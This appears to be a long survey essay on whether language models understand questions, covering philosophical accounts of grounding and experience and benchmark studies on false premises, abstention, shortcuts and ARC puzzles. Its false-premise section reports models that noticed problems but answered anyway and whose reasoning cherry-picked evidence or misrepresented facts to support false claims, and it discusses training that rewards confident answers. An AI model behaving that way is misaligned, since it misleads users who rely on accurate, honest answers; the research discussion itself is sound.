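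One explanation of referential grounding draws on theories of how brain states come to be about things. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke in an empty forest doesn't represent fire, because no system uses that information. A system's states must also be able to be wrong. Suppose flies, and occasionally bees, set off a certain state in a frog's brain. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and would never be mistaken.

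*Teleological* theories of content solve this by appealing to function. Evolution preserved the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and it is in error when a bee sets it off. Learning can also give states a function.

In pretraining, a model's states acquire the function of predicting text, including its mistakes. If many writers wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia, predicting this error improves the model's performance. But when people later rank the model's answers, those who care about accuracy will prefer "Canberra". Training then strengthens the states that lead to "Canberra", and it does so because Canberra is the capital. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, training on human preferences can thus give states the function of representing the world. A model that answers "Sydney" has then made a mistake by a standard that comes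 from its own training.

The account depends on what the people who rank the answers reward. If they prefer whatever sounds right, the function of the model's states may be to produce answers that sound right, and a confident falsehood that pleases the rankers would count as a success. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that training on these rankings makes much difference. He regards it as mainly a way to control output, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it.

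Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that selection can give a function to a state it only preserves, as natural selection keeps eyes working even in species whose eyes have long stopped changing. But this would have the odd consequence that two models could be almost identical inside and yet only one would have states about Australia, because only that one had the right history. Someone deciding whether to rely on the models' answers would have little reason to care about this difference. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard grounded states as at most an important step towards understanding.

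### What images and action add

Many current models accept images, and some operate software or robots. The table sets out what this adds on each account.

| Account | Image input | Action in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Supplies the sensory categories that basic words name | Gives practice in handling and sorting things |
| Bender and Koller | Can teach part of meaning, as far as the data reveal what speakers intend | Can show whether a listener has understood |
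| Inherited reference | Not needed | Not needed |
| Conceptual role | Adds the look of things to a concept's role | Adds knowledge of goals and consequences |
| Content from training | Adds information about the world, but not necessarily content | Can provide feedback that gives states a function |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network trained on the recordings of millions of lives to predict what comes next. This network would have far more information about the world than a text model does, but it too would have only records of other people's interactions with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière place the network on the same scale as text models, only much further along.

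An octopus that had trained on labelled photographs and had a camera on the beach could find the coconut. That would remove the failure in Bender and Koller's story, though Harnad would still want to know whether the octopus could recognise coconuts reliably in poor light or among other round fruit. Acting also lets a system try an idea and see it fail, which recordings do not. If it builds the catapult and sees the rope snap, it gets evidence about ropes that does not depend on anyone's description.

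### The experience of understanding

In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* the philosopher Cheryl Chen observes that people assume someone who says "It's raining" knows about weather and has felt rain on their skin. She concludes that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Her example combines contact with the world and conscious experience, but contact can occur without experience, since a rain gauge is in contact with rain and presumably feels nothing.

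In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the news in French. They hear much the same sounds, but Strawson argues that their experiences are very different because Jacques also experiences what the sounds mean. Strawson calls this "understanding-experience". If this experience is an essential part of understanding, a system that has no experiences cannot understand the news, however well it answers questions about it. Similarly, the physicist Roger Penrose, quoted in Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi's *Understanding without Consciousness*, says that in normal usage "understanding" requires some awareness.

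Strawson is surely right that Jack and Jacques have different experiences. It is harder to show that Jacques's experience is part of his understanding rather than something that usually goes with it. If a friend says "Let's meet at the bank" and means the river bank, a listener who thinks of a financial bank has the experience of understanding but has misunderstood, so the experience is not enough for understanding. Jacques also understands French while he is asleep, in the sense that he has not lost the language. Strawson's defenders can reply that he understands it then only because he would have the right experiences if he woke up and listened, so this example does not settle whether understanding requires the experience.

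People also overrate how well they understand things, such as bicycle pedals. Leonid Rozenblit and Keil tested this in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). In their first study, sixteen graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood various devices on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of them worked, such as a zip or a cylinder lock, and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and gave another rating. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated how much they had understood at the beginning.

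On average, the ratings fell after the students tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth* and found it in other groups of students too. The drop was much smaller or absent when they asked about capital cities, film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits. They suggest that people mistake seeing the parts of a device for knowing how the parts work together.

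The study shows that people's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether they understand. This undermines the argument that machines don't understand because, unlike people, they can't feel their own understanding. But the students were judging how well they could explain a mechanism, while Jacques is following a sentence, and he may be much more reliable about that. Even if the feeling is unreliable, understanding could still require some conscious experience.

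Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that understanding doesn't require consciousness. They distinguish the structure of meaning from someone's conscious access to it. For example, once mathematicians had defined the notion of a group, groups had many properties that nobody had yet thought of. They infer that meaning doesn't depend on anyone's experience of it, and that language models operate on meaning in this sense without being conscious.

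Their example shows that a structure can exist without experience, but not that a system can grasp one without experience. Before anyone discovered a given theorem about groups, its truth did not depend on anybody's experience, but nobody understood the theorem either. They add that the mathematics of quantum theory describes patterns of meaning in both human thought and text from language models. Even if it does, the shared pattern would not show whether consciousness was necessary to produce the thought or the text.

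Two other defences in their paper are more persuasive. Christopher Manning treats understanding as a rich network of connections that a system can have to varying degrees. Blaise Agüera y Arcas leaves open whether understanding involves emotion, and asks how anybody would tell "real" understanding from "fake". His challenge is fair where the supposed difference would never affect what a system can do. The abilities that philosophers associate with understanding why, such as tracing what would change if a cause were different, do not obviously involve feeling. Anyone who claims that understanding always requires experience has to explain what experience adds to these abilities, and for some subjects there is a good explanation.

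### Grief, love and knowing what something is like

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Grief seems to work in the same way. A person who has never lost anyone can read memoirs and medical studies about grief for years and then say, after a parent's death, that they had no idea what it was like.

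David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that Mary learns no new fact when she leaves the room but gains abilities, such as the ability to imagine and remember red. People who think of understanding as a set of abilities can therefore agree that Mary lacked something before she left. They can also agree that a system without feelings lacks the ability to recall the feeling of grief, even if it can describe grief very well.

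Experience of bereavement is not enough to understand other people's grief. A widower who felt mostly relief after a long illness may badly misjudge a neighbour whose husband died suddenly. A counsellor who has never been bereaved but has listened to hundreds of bereaved people may know much better what the neighbour will find hard and which well-meant remarks will hurt. Observation and testimony can teach these things, so a language model could in principle learn them from text. Knowing what it is like to grieve is a narrower kind of understanding, and the case that it requires experience is strong.

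### Arithmetic, strawberries and grief

Neither condition is very convincing as a requirement for understanding a question about arithmetic, such as whether 91 is prime. Numbers don't cause anything, so nobody has causal contact with them as people do with coconuts. If understanding required such contact, people would not understand arithmetic either. The meaning of "prime" lies in its connections with division and multiplication, which text can convey. It is reasonable to expect a system that understands numbers to count things, but it can do this with text by counting the words in a sentence. The question also doesn't depend on whether anyone has a feeling when they see that 91 is 7 × 13.

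Questions about strawberries vary in what they require. Answering "Are strawberries related to roses?" takes words that refer to the right plants and some knowledge of botany. A model can inherit the reference from other speakers and learn the botany from text. "Are the strawberries in this bowl ripe?" requires information about those particular strawberries, from a camera or someone's description. A person who has only read about strawberries may understand this question perfectly and still be unable to answer it. "What do strawberries taste like?" has a useful answer in words, such as "sweet and slightly sour", but knowing the taste seems to require having tasted something like it.

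Most questions about grief are in principle no harder than the one about roses, even for a model that has never felt anything. It can learn from text why the first anniversary of a death is often difficult, or why someone might laugh at a funeral. To say how a particular woman is coping, it needs information about her, just as it needed information from the bowl of strawberries. Experience becomes a plausible requirement when she asks the model whether it knows what her grief is like. The correct answer would be "no", but the model could still understand the question, because it can grasp what would make "yes" true.

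## Evidence on whether models grasp the questions put to them

A multiple-choice score shows that a system understood the questions only if the system needed them to get that score. Researchers have checked this by deleting the questions and leaving only the answer options. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) notes that several researchers reported in 2018 that systems could still do well on some tests this way. For the same paper, researchers trained their own science-exam system on the options alone, and it scored 38 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. They took the low score as a sign that their exam questions were hard to answer without reading them.

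Later language models did well on other tests without special training. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options from three tests but not the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer, in one case by 33 percentage points. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reported that a small model trained on the options alone picked the right one 83 per cent of the time on TruthfulQA v2, a test about common misconceptions. Guessing would score at most 50 per cent, even if each question had only two options.

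Models may be able to pick the right answer without seeing the question because the wrong options are poorly written. If three options repeat a popular myth and the fourth says that nothing happens, the fourth stands out. A model may also work out the missing question from the options. Given "Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth", anyone who knows Australia will suspect a question about its capital. Balepur and colleagues found that models could sometimes infer a relevant question, and occasionally the original one, but not often enough to explain their scores. They also found no evidence that memorised test items alone explained the scores. Preferences for individual options did not fully explain the scores either, which suggests that the models also compared the options with one another.

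Reconstructing a question from the answer options takes a good idea of what they could be answers to, so it is hardly a sign of failing to understand questions. A model that scores well without the question may still use the question when it has one. A better test would keep the four cities but ask which of them hosted the 2000 Olympics. If a system still answered "Canberra", that would show it had ignored the question.

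### The same question in different words

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, build a general test on this idea. Answers should change when the user wants something different and stay the same when only the wording changes. Let π(· | *p*) be the probabilities a model gives to all possible answers to a prompt *p*. The model comprehends intent if, for any two prompts,

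π(· | *p*₁) = π(· | *p*₂) when the intent is the same, and

π(· | *p*₁) ≠ π(· | *p*₂) when it differs.

Few models could meet this standard exactly, so the researchers ask why a model's answers vary. They use questions with numerical answers, scale each answer *v* so that the total variance is 1, and divide that variance into three shares:

IS = Var(E[*v* | intent])

AS = E[Var(E[*v* | prompt] | intent)]

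MU = E[Var(*v* | prompt)]

IS + AS + MU = 1

Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share of variation in a model's answers due to differences in what the user wants. Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share due to wording, and model uncertainty (MU) is the variation that remains when the same model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

Suppose a model estimates how many minutes it takes to reach a station by bicycle or on foot. Each question has two wordings, and the model answers each wording twice.

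| Prompt | Answers | Average for the wording | Average for the intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling, first wording | 8, 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Cycling, second wording | 16, 22 | 19 | 15 |
| Walking, first wording | 18, 24 | 21 | 25 |
| Walking, second wording | 26, 32 | 29 | 25 |

The average of all eight answers is 20. Each intent's average is 5 away from 20, each wording's average is 4 away from its intent's, and each answer is 3 away from its wording's. Squaring these distances gives 25, 16 and 9, which add up to the total variance of 50. Dividing each by 50 gives an IS of 0.50, an AS of 0.32 and an MU of 0.18. Half the variation comes from the difference between cycling and walking, and nearly a third comes from the wording, which should not matter.

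Kunievsky and Evans collected nearly 1.8 million answers from three LLaMA and two Gemma models, on estimation tasks in areas such as transport and personal finance. Each task had 12 intents and 10 wordings. The researchers produced the wordings by translating prompts through several languages and back into English. Intent explained about 20 per cent of the variation in answers in the two smallest models, which have 3 and 8 billion weights, and about 50 per cent in the three larger models, which have 12 to 70 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

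Individual tasks varied much more. When the smallest model estimated how many bicycles cross a bridge per hour at different times, the shares were 0.03 for intent, 0.04 for wording and 0.93 for uncertainty. It gave much the same scatter of numbers for mornings as for weekends. When the largest model estimated waiting times for things like buses and parcels, the shares were 0.76 for intent, 0.14 for wording and 0.09 for uncertainty. Asked how many hours a month a city department spends coordinating events, one model answered around 40 for some wordings and well over 100 for others.

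A low share for intent may only show that the model doesn't know how traffic differs between mornings and weekends. Sensitivity to wording is better evidence that the model has trouble understanding the question, although some of it may arise because paraphrases changed the question's meaning. Two people checked a sample of the paraphrases, and one thought 5 per cent had changed the meaning while the other thought 9 per cent had.

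Passing the test would not be enough for understanding either. A program that always answered 7 to the cycling question and 3,000 to the walking question, however they were worded, would get a perfect score for intent. It would have sorted wordings by what the user wants, which is part of understanding a question, but without any grasp of what a sensible answer looks like. Kunievsky and Evans also use an odd definition of intent, in which two prompts have the same intent if they call for the same distribution of answers. A question about a fair coin and one about the sign of a random number, each to be answered with 1 or 0, then have the same intent, though most people would say they are different questions.

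### Questions with a false premise

A model that understands a question's assumptions should be able to object when they are false. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question about whether the claim is true to a demand for an article supporting it, with citations. In December 2025, they tested six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without *reasoning* (written intermediate steps).

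Reasoning raised the models' overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 per cent. With reasoning, they still failed to challenge between 26 and 42 per cent of the false claims, averaged over the five strengths, and between 37 and 70 per cent at the greatest strength. The figures for the greatest strength are weak evidence of misunderstanding, because a model that writes a one-sided article when asked may have understood the request very well.

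Newer models seem to do better on nonsensical questions, such as those collected in *BullshitBench*. One example, given by the technology site AI Productivity, asks how the font weight of invoices affects EBITDA, a measure of profit. Three models judge whether each response is a clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense, according to Steel.dev. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, after which Anthropic's Claude models began to push back more than 70 per cent of the time. Other recent models did worse. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* recorded 34 clear pushbacks and 39 partial challenges from GPT-5.5 chat on 100 questions. Some of the "nonsense" can also be read in a way that makes sense. Bold type uses slightly more ink, so it would be reasonable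 for a model to answer that the effect on profit is real but tiny.

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested questions with true presuppositions as well as false ones, because a system that objected to every question would get full marks on a test containing only false ones. Methods that caught more false presuppositions generally rejected more true ones. The researchers also read 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots and found a false presupposition in only about 13. When they weighted the results to reflect that proportion, simply asking the model the question worked best.

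Even a fairly good checker can do badly when few questions contain false presuppositions. On one set of synthetic questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 94 per cent of the false presuppositions but also rejected 24 per cent of the true ones. If those rates held for 1,000 real questions with one presupposition each, 130 of them false, it would correctly challenge about 122 of the 130 and wrongly challenge about 206 of the other 870.

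In this experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the models the presuppositions already written out, so the models did not have to find them in the questions. The errors therefore came from misjudging facts, which may also be why models accept false premises in the other tests.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) avoids the problem by inventing premises that no general knowledge could confirm or refute. The paper adds one to each of 150 word problems. In one problem, which doesn't mention any prices, the question is how many dollars Jones makes in total. With the added premise that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that there was no financial information. With the premise that Jones sells each item for $3, it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. When the invented premise supplied a usable number, four small models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point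 out that the question was unanswerable.

The model evidently detected that the price was missing, because its answer to the Ohio version pointed this out. But nobody had told it to reject premises in the question, and "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" is a reasonable way to ask someone to assume a price. Madiraju accepts this reading. It fits less well with the finding that models sometimes attributed an invented premise to the passage they had to read, which is a mistake about the passage however one interprets the question.

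### Noticing that information is missing

"My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" has no definite answer without the dog's weight. The example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked information, and others were ambiguous, rested on false premises or had no known answer. A model *abstained* if it declined to give a definite answer, for instance by saying what was missing or asking for it.

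Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining on unanswerable questions. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but did not make it abstain more, and on one dataset it abstained less. The written reasoning often included expressions of doubt before a definite answer.

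This suggests that in some of the failures the model had noticed the problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether models notice that information is missing and whether they then abstain. A language model read the reasoning of two other models, versions of DeepSeek and Qwen from 2025, and judged whether that reasoning mentioned the missing information. The researchers then checked whether the final answer abstained. They also retrained both models in two ways. *Plain RL* rewards abstaining on defective questions and answering sound ones correctly. *Judge-Then-Solve* also makes the model state whether a question is answerable before it starts to solve it.

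The table breaks down the results per 100 unanswerable questions. A model that abstained is assumed to have noticed the defect, which was true of all 200 abstentions the researchers checked by hand. The table omits Qwen after plain RL because the paper gives two different detection rates for it.

| Model and training | Did not notice | Noticed but answered | Noticed and abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
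| DeepSeek, original | 55 | 27 | 19 |
| DeepSeek, plain RL | 35 | 12 | 53 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 11 | 0 | 89 |
| Qwen, original | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 27 | 1 | 72 |

About half the time, the original models never mentioned the defect in their written reasoning, and in roughly another 30 per cent of cases they mentioned it but answered anyway. Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the second kind of failure and reduced the first. It also made the models more cautious with sound questions. DeepSeek's share of correct answers to these fell from 92 to 87 per cent, and Qwen's from 98 to 93.

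In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two failures by interrupting models mid-reasoning. Their prompt told five models to reply "I don't know" if a mathematics problem lacked information, so an answer could not be a cooperative guess at what the user wanted. The models still abstained on only 17 to 54 per cent of defective problems. In some failures the model invented an answer, and in others it repeated itself until it reached its length limit.

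When the researchers interrupted models that were reasoning in circles and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly said "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the cases. The models could also often explain the defect, but this is less impressive because the researchers, by asking why the question was unanswerable, had already told them that it was. Finding a defect when told there is one is easier than noticing it unprompted. Liu and colleagues could also usually tell sound problems from defective ones by reading the models' internal activity, a method that does not depend on a leading question.

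The results for false premises are similar. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two models had supported a false claim, and found doubt in the reasoning in 57 per cent of them. This doesn't show that the models detected the false premise, since a model may express doubt without identifying what is wrong. But in 43 per cent of the responses, the models' reasoning included selecting favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts, which is hard to explain as a failure to notice the assumption in the question.

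### How training rewards an answer

Many reasoning models learn from problems with a known solution. Suppose the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a probability *p* of being right then has an expected reward of *p* if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering has the higher expected reward even when *p* is tiny. If every training problem has a solution, the model also never learns that some problems have none. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives this kind of training as one reason models confidently answer questions that don't contain enough information to determine an answer.

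The best evidence that training is responsible comes from comparing a model before and after a training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage. The early stages made the model abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, though not on those with missing context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, made it abstain less.

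Changing the reward changes the behaviour, as the results for plain RL show. But even that reward often favours answering. It gives 1 for abstaining on a defective question and −1 for abstaining on a sound one, while a correct answer to a sound question earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Let *q* be the probability that the question is defective and *r* the chance of solving it if it is sound. The expected rewards are

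answering: (1 − *q*) × *r*

abstaining: *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

With *r* = 0.9, abstaining is the better choice only if *q*, the probability that the question is defective, is above about 0.66. A model that put this probability at 60 per cent would do better to answer, even though it thought the question was probably defective. Training can therefore encourage the "noticed but answered" pattern. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that models were less confident in "I don't know" when they went on to answer than when they abstained.

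Plain RL also made the DeepSeek model mention missing information more often, up from 45 to 65 per cent of cases. It may have learned to look for defects, or it may have already noticed more of them than it wrote down. The written reasoning doesn't show which, so the share of failures due to not noticing may be smaller than the table suggests.

Telling a model to check questions for defects has mixed results. Kirichenko and colleagues found that an instruction describing when to abstain helped, with few unnecessary abstentions. But in a small test by Madiraju, making one model label each question before responding cut its accuracy on sound questions from 61 to 39 per cent.

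### Asking for what is missing

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* trains models to choose between asking for a missing fact, giving an answer that depends on it, and abstaining. If a dog's owner asks for a drug dose without giving the dog's weight, "I don't know" is a poor reply. A model could instead ask what the dog weighs, or reply that the dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram. Either reply is better evidence of understanding than a refusal, because a model that refuses at random will sometimes be right, while one that asks for the dog's weight rather than its age has identified what the answer depends on. Similarly, a model that is asked how the Giants did last night, and asks whether the user means the baseball or the football team, has recognized that the question is ambiguous.

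*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains models to do this over several turns. The reward is lower if the model is slow to detect missing information, and higher if it uses that information well once it receives it. The trained models detected missing premises more often and solved more of the problems, including in subjects outside their training. The user in these experiments was a program that always supplied the correct missing fact. Real users may not know what their dog weighs, and someone who asks for help choosing a career may not yet have formed the preferences the model needs to know.

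### People who miss the premise

People overlook false premises too. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's and the researchers had warned them that some questions might contain mistakes. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. It depends on the wrong name being similar enough to the right one, and few people make the mistake if the question names Nixon instead.

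When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. In a 1991 study by Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit, participants missed many such errors even when told to take every question literally and point out anything wrong. This suggests that they weren't just noticing the errors and politely answering the question they assumed was meant. People seem to check the words of a question only roughly against what they remember, and "Moses" is close enough to "Noah". We don't conclude that they can't understand questions about the Bible, and we shouldn't conclude that a model can't understand questions because it misses one false premise. That defence is weaker if the model keeps missing false premises after a clear instruction to look for them.

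People also answer questions they can see are defective. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Many added the numbers and answered 36. Some pupils remarked that they didn't see what the animals had to do with the captain, but gave a number anyway. They had learned at school to expect a numerical answer to any problem containing numbers.

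## Behavioural tests that separate understanding from pattern matching

The pupils who added sheep to goats to find a captain's age were relying on a *shortcut*, a cue that goes with the right answer in the test material but has no bearing on why the answer is right. These pupils and those who understand what the numbers stand for would all get full marks on ordinary addition exercises, but the question about the captain distinguishes the two groups.

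The best-known example of a shortcut comes from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who answered sums by tapping his hoof. He was right so often that many people believed he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. He had been responding to slight changes in posture that people made, without noticing, when he reached the right number of taps. Testing him on more sums under the original conditions would not have revealed this.

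### What makes a pass informative

How strongly a pass indicates understanding depends on how often systems would pass with understanding and how often they would pass without it. In an invented example, 100 of 200 systems understand a subject and the other 100 rely on shortcuts. If 95 of those that understand and 60 of those that rely on shortcuts pass a test, 95 of the 155 passes come from systems that understand. A pass therefore raises the probability of understanding from 50 per cent to only 61 per cent.

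Now suppose a better test, which only 10 per cent of the systems with shortcuts pass. There are 105 passes, 95 of them from systems that understand, so a pass raises the probability to 90 per cent. In general, if U stands for understanding,

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) × P(U) / [P(pass | U) × P(U) + P(pass | not U) × P(not U)]

Five passes on tests of the first kind would raise the probability to about 91 per cent only if the tests were independent. They rarely are, because a shortcut that works on one usually works on the others.

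Nobody knows the true pass rates for language models. Estimates of how many would pass without understanding depend on which shortcuts researchers have thought of, so two people can accept the same score but disagree widely about what it shows.

### Changing the surface of a problem

Researchers can make a shortcut fail by changing a problem's details while keeping its structure. GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024, turned mathematics problems into templates so that researchers could generate many versions of each. A simple template might be "Ann has *x* apples and gives away *y*". According to the summary in *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), small variations were enough to expose brittleness in the models of the time.

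A more recent experiment used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. As *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary labels, so replacing them with others should make no difference to a system that has grasped the rule.

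In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced every digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&" and gave GPT-5.2 both the original and the altered version. They ran each test twice.

| Puzzles | Solved with digits | Solved with symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original set) | 77% and 81% | 63% and 67% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder set) | 23% and 23% | 17% and 13% |

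They conclude that GPT-5.2 had adapted too closely to the digits during training. That is reasonable, but the tokeniser may also split a row of symbols differently from a row of digits, which could make the grid harder to read. Even with symbols, the model kept more than four-fifths of its score on the original puzzles, so most of its success there didn't depend on the digits.

### Defining a concept and then using it

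People who can explain what a haiku is can normally recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same is true of language models. It covered 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, first defined each concept. They then judged whether examples fitted it, produced examples that met set conditions, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit.

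The models defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. But when asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the production tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. They also misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half that random guessing would misjudge. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't. The researchers call this *Potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors.

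They use these results to question whether exams designed for people can test machines. Let an interpretation *f* of a concept sort every possible example into valid and invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define haikus wrongly and write them wrongly in the same way. If *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, an exam needs only a small set of questions S such that

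if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in S, then *f* = *f*\*

Nobody who misunderstands the concept in a human way can answer every question in S correctly. The exam is equally good for machines if they can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can. Otherwise, a model may answer every question in S correctly and still misinterpret the concept.

This argument seems right, but the experiment gives only moderate support for the claim that the models lacked the concepts. To show that the tasks weren't too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, rather than scores from people who did the same tasks. Many people can define a sonnet but couldn't write one. A language model also receives tokens rather than sounds, so it may have trouble with rhymes and syllables for reasons that have little to do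 with the concept. That wouldn't explain why the researchers found the same gap in game theory. Whether the gap comes from conflicting representations inside the models is a separate question.

*PotARCin* applies the same idea to newer models and ARC puzzles. After seeing the example grids, a model has to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it;
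- make up a new pair that does;
- repair a pair that doesn't;
- work backwards from a final grid to a possible starting grid.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid in 88 per cent of the ordinary puzzles but succeeded at all five tasks in only 38 per cent. Kimi K2.5 produced the right grid in only 63 per cent but succeeded at all five tasks in 39 per cent. The ordinary score is therefore a poor guide to which of these two models can use a rule more flexibly.

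The drop is less impressive than it looks, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A system that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. To check how much the variety of tasks added, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles on which it had passed everything. One attempt at each of the five tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while five attempts at a single task did so in 20.2 per cent. So most of these failures were of a sort that repeating one task would also have revealed.

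They also report that models often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program. But each task began in a new session, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have inferred a different one. That would show that its grasp of the puzzle was unstable, but not that it ignored a rule it had stated.

On 50 new puzzles, no model succeeded at all five tasks more than 8 per cent of the time. The team kept a puzzle only if at least one colleague who hadn't written it could produce the right grid. That shows people can solve the puzzles, but not how often they would succeed at all five tasks.

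### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A puzzle often has more than one rule that fits the examples. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a collection of simpler ARC-style puzzles, the starting grid is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the least common colours and return the one with the second-smallest code number.

In the row 2, 5, 8, the middle colour is 5, and Claude's rule also gives 5. In the row 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. A test with only ascending rows could not distinguish the two rules.

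In their main experiment, Beger and colleagues therefore asked for both the final grid and the rule in words. They gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) 480 ConceptARC tests covering 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or top and bottom. The models could also run small programs. The researchers sorted the rules into those that the puzzles' designers had intended, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong.

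With the grids given as text, o3 produced the right grid in 76 per cent of the tests, compared with 73 per cent for people in an earlier study. But o3 gave a wrong or unintended rule with about 27 per cent of its right grids. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19 per cent for Claude and 7 per cent for people. For almost a fifth of people's right grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9 per cent.

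The table compares the percentage of all 480 tests with right grids to the percentage with intended rules. The figures for intended rules in text are calculated from the paper's breakdown of right and wrong grids.

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Image: right grid | Image: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | 57 | 29 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 46 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 57 | 7 | 14 |

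With text input, o3 produced the right grid about 20 percentage points more often than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. With images, o3, Claude and Gemini all stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Judging by the grids alone would therefore overestimate how well o3 and Gemini grasped the intended ideas in text, and underestimate how well all three models grasped them in images.

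The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and the models received digits. A person who sees only digits has less reason to treat their numerical order as meaningless, and might use some of the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. An unintended rule is also not a mistake if the examples allow it.

A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its grid, although the two matched in more than 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked. When they ran a sample of tests three times each, the model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only slightly more than half of the tests. The results are therefore better evidence of general tendencies than of how a model solves a particular puzzle.

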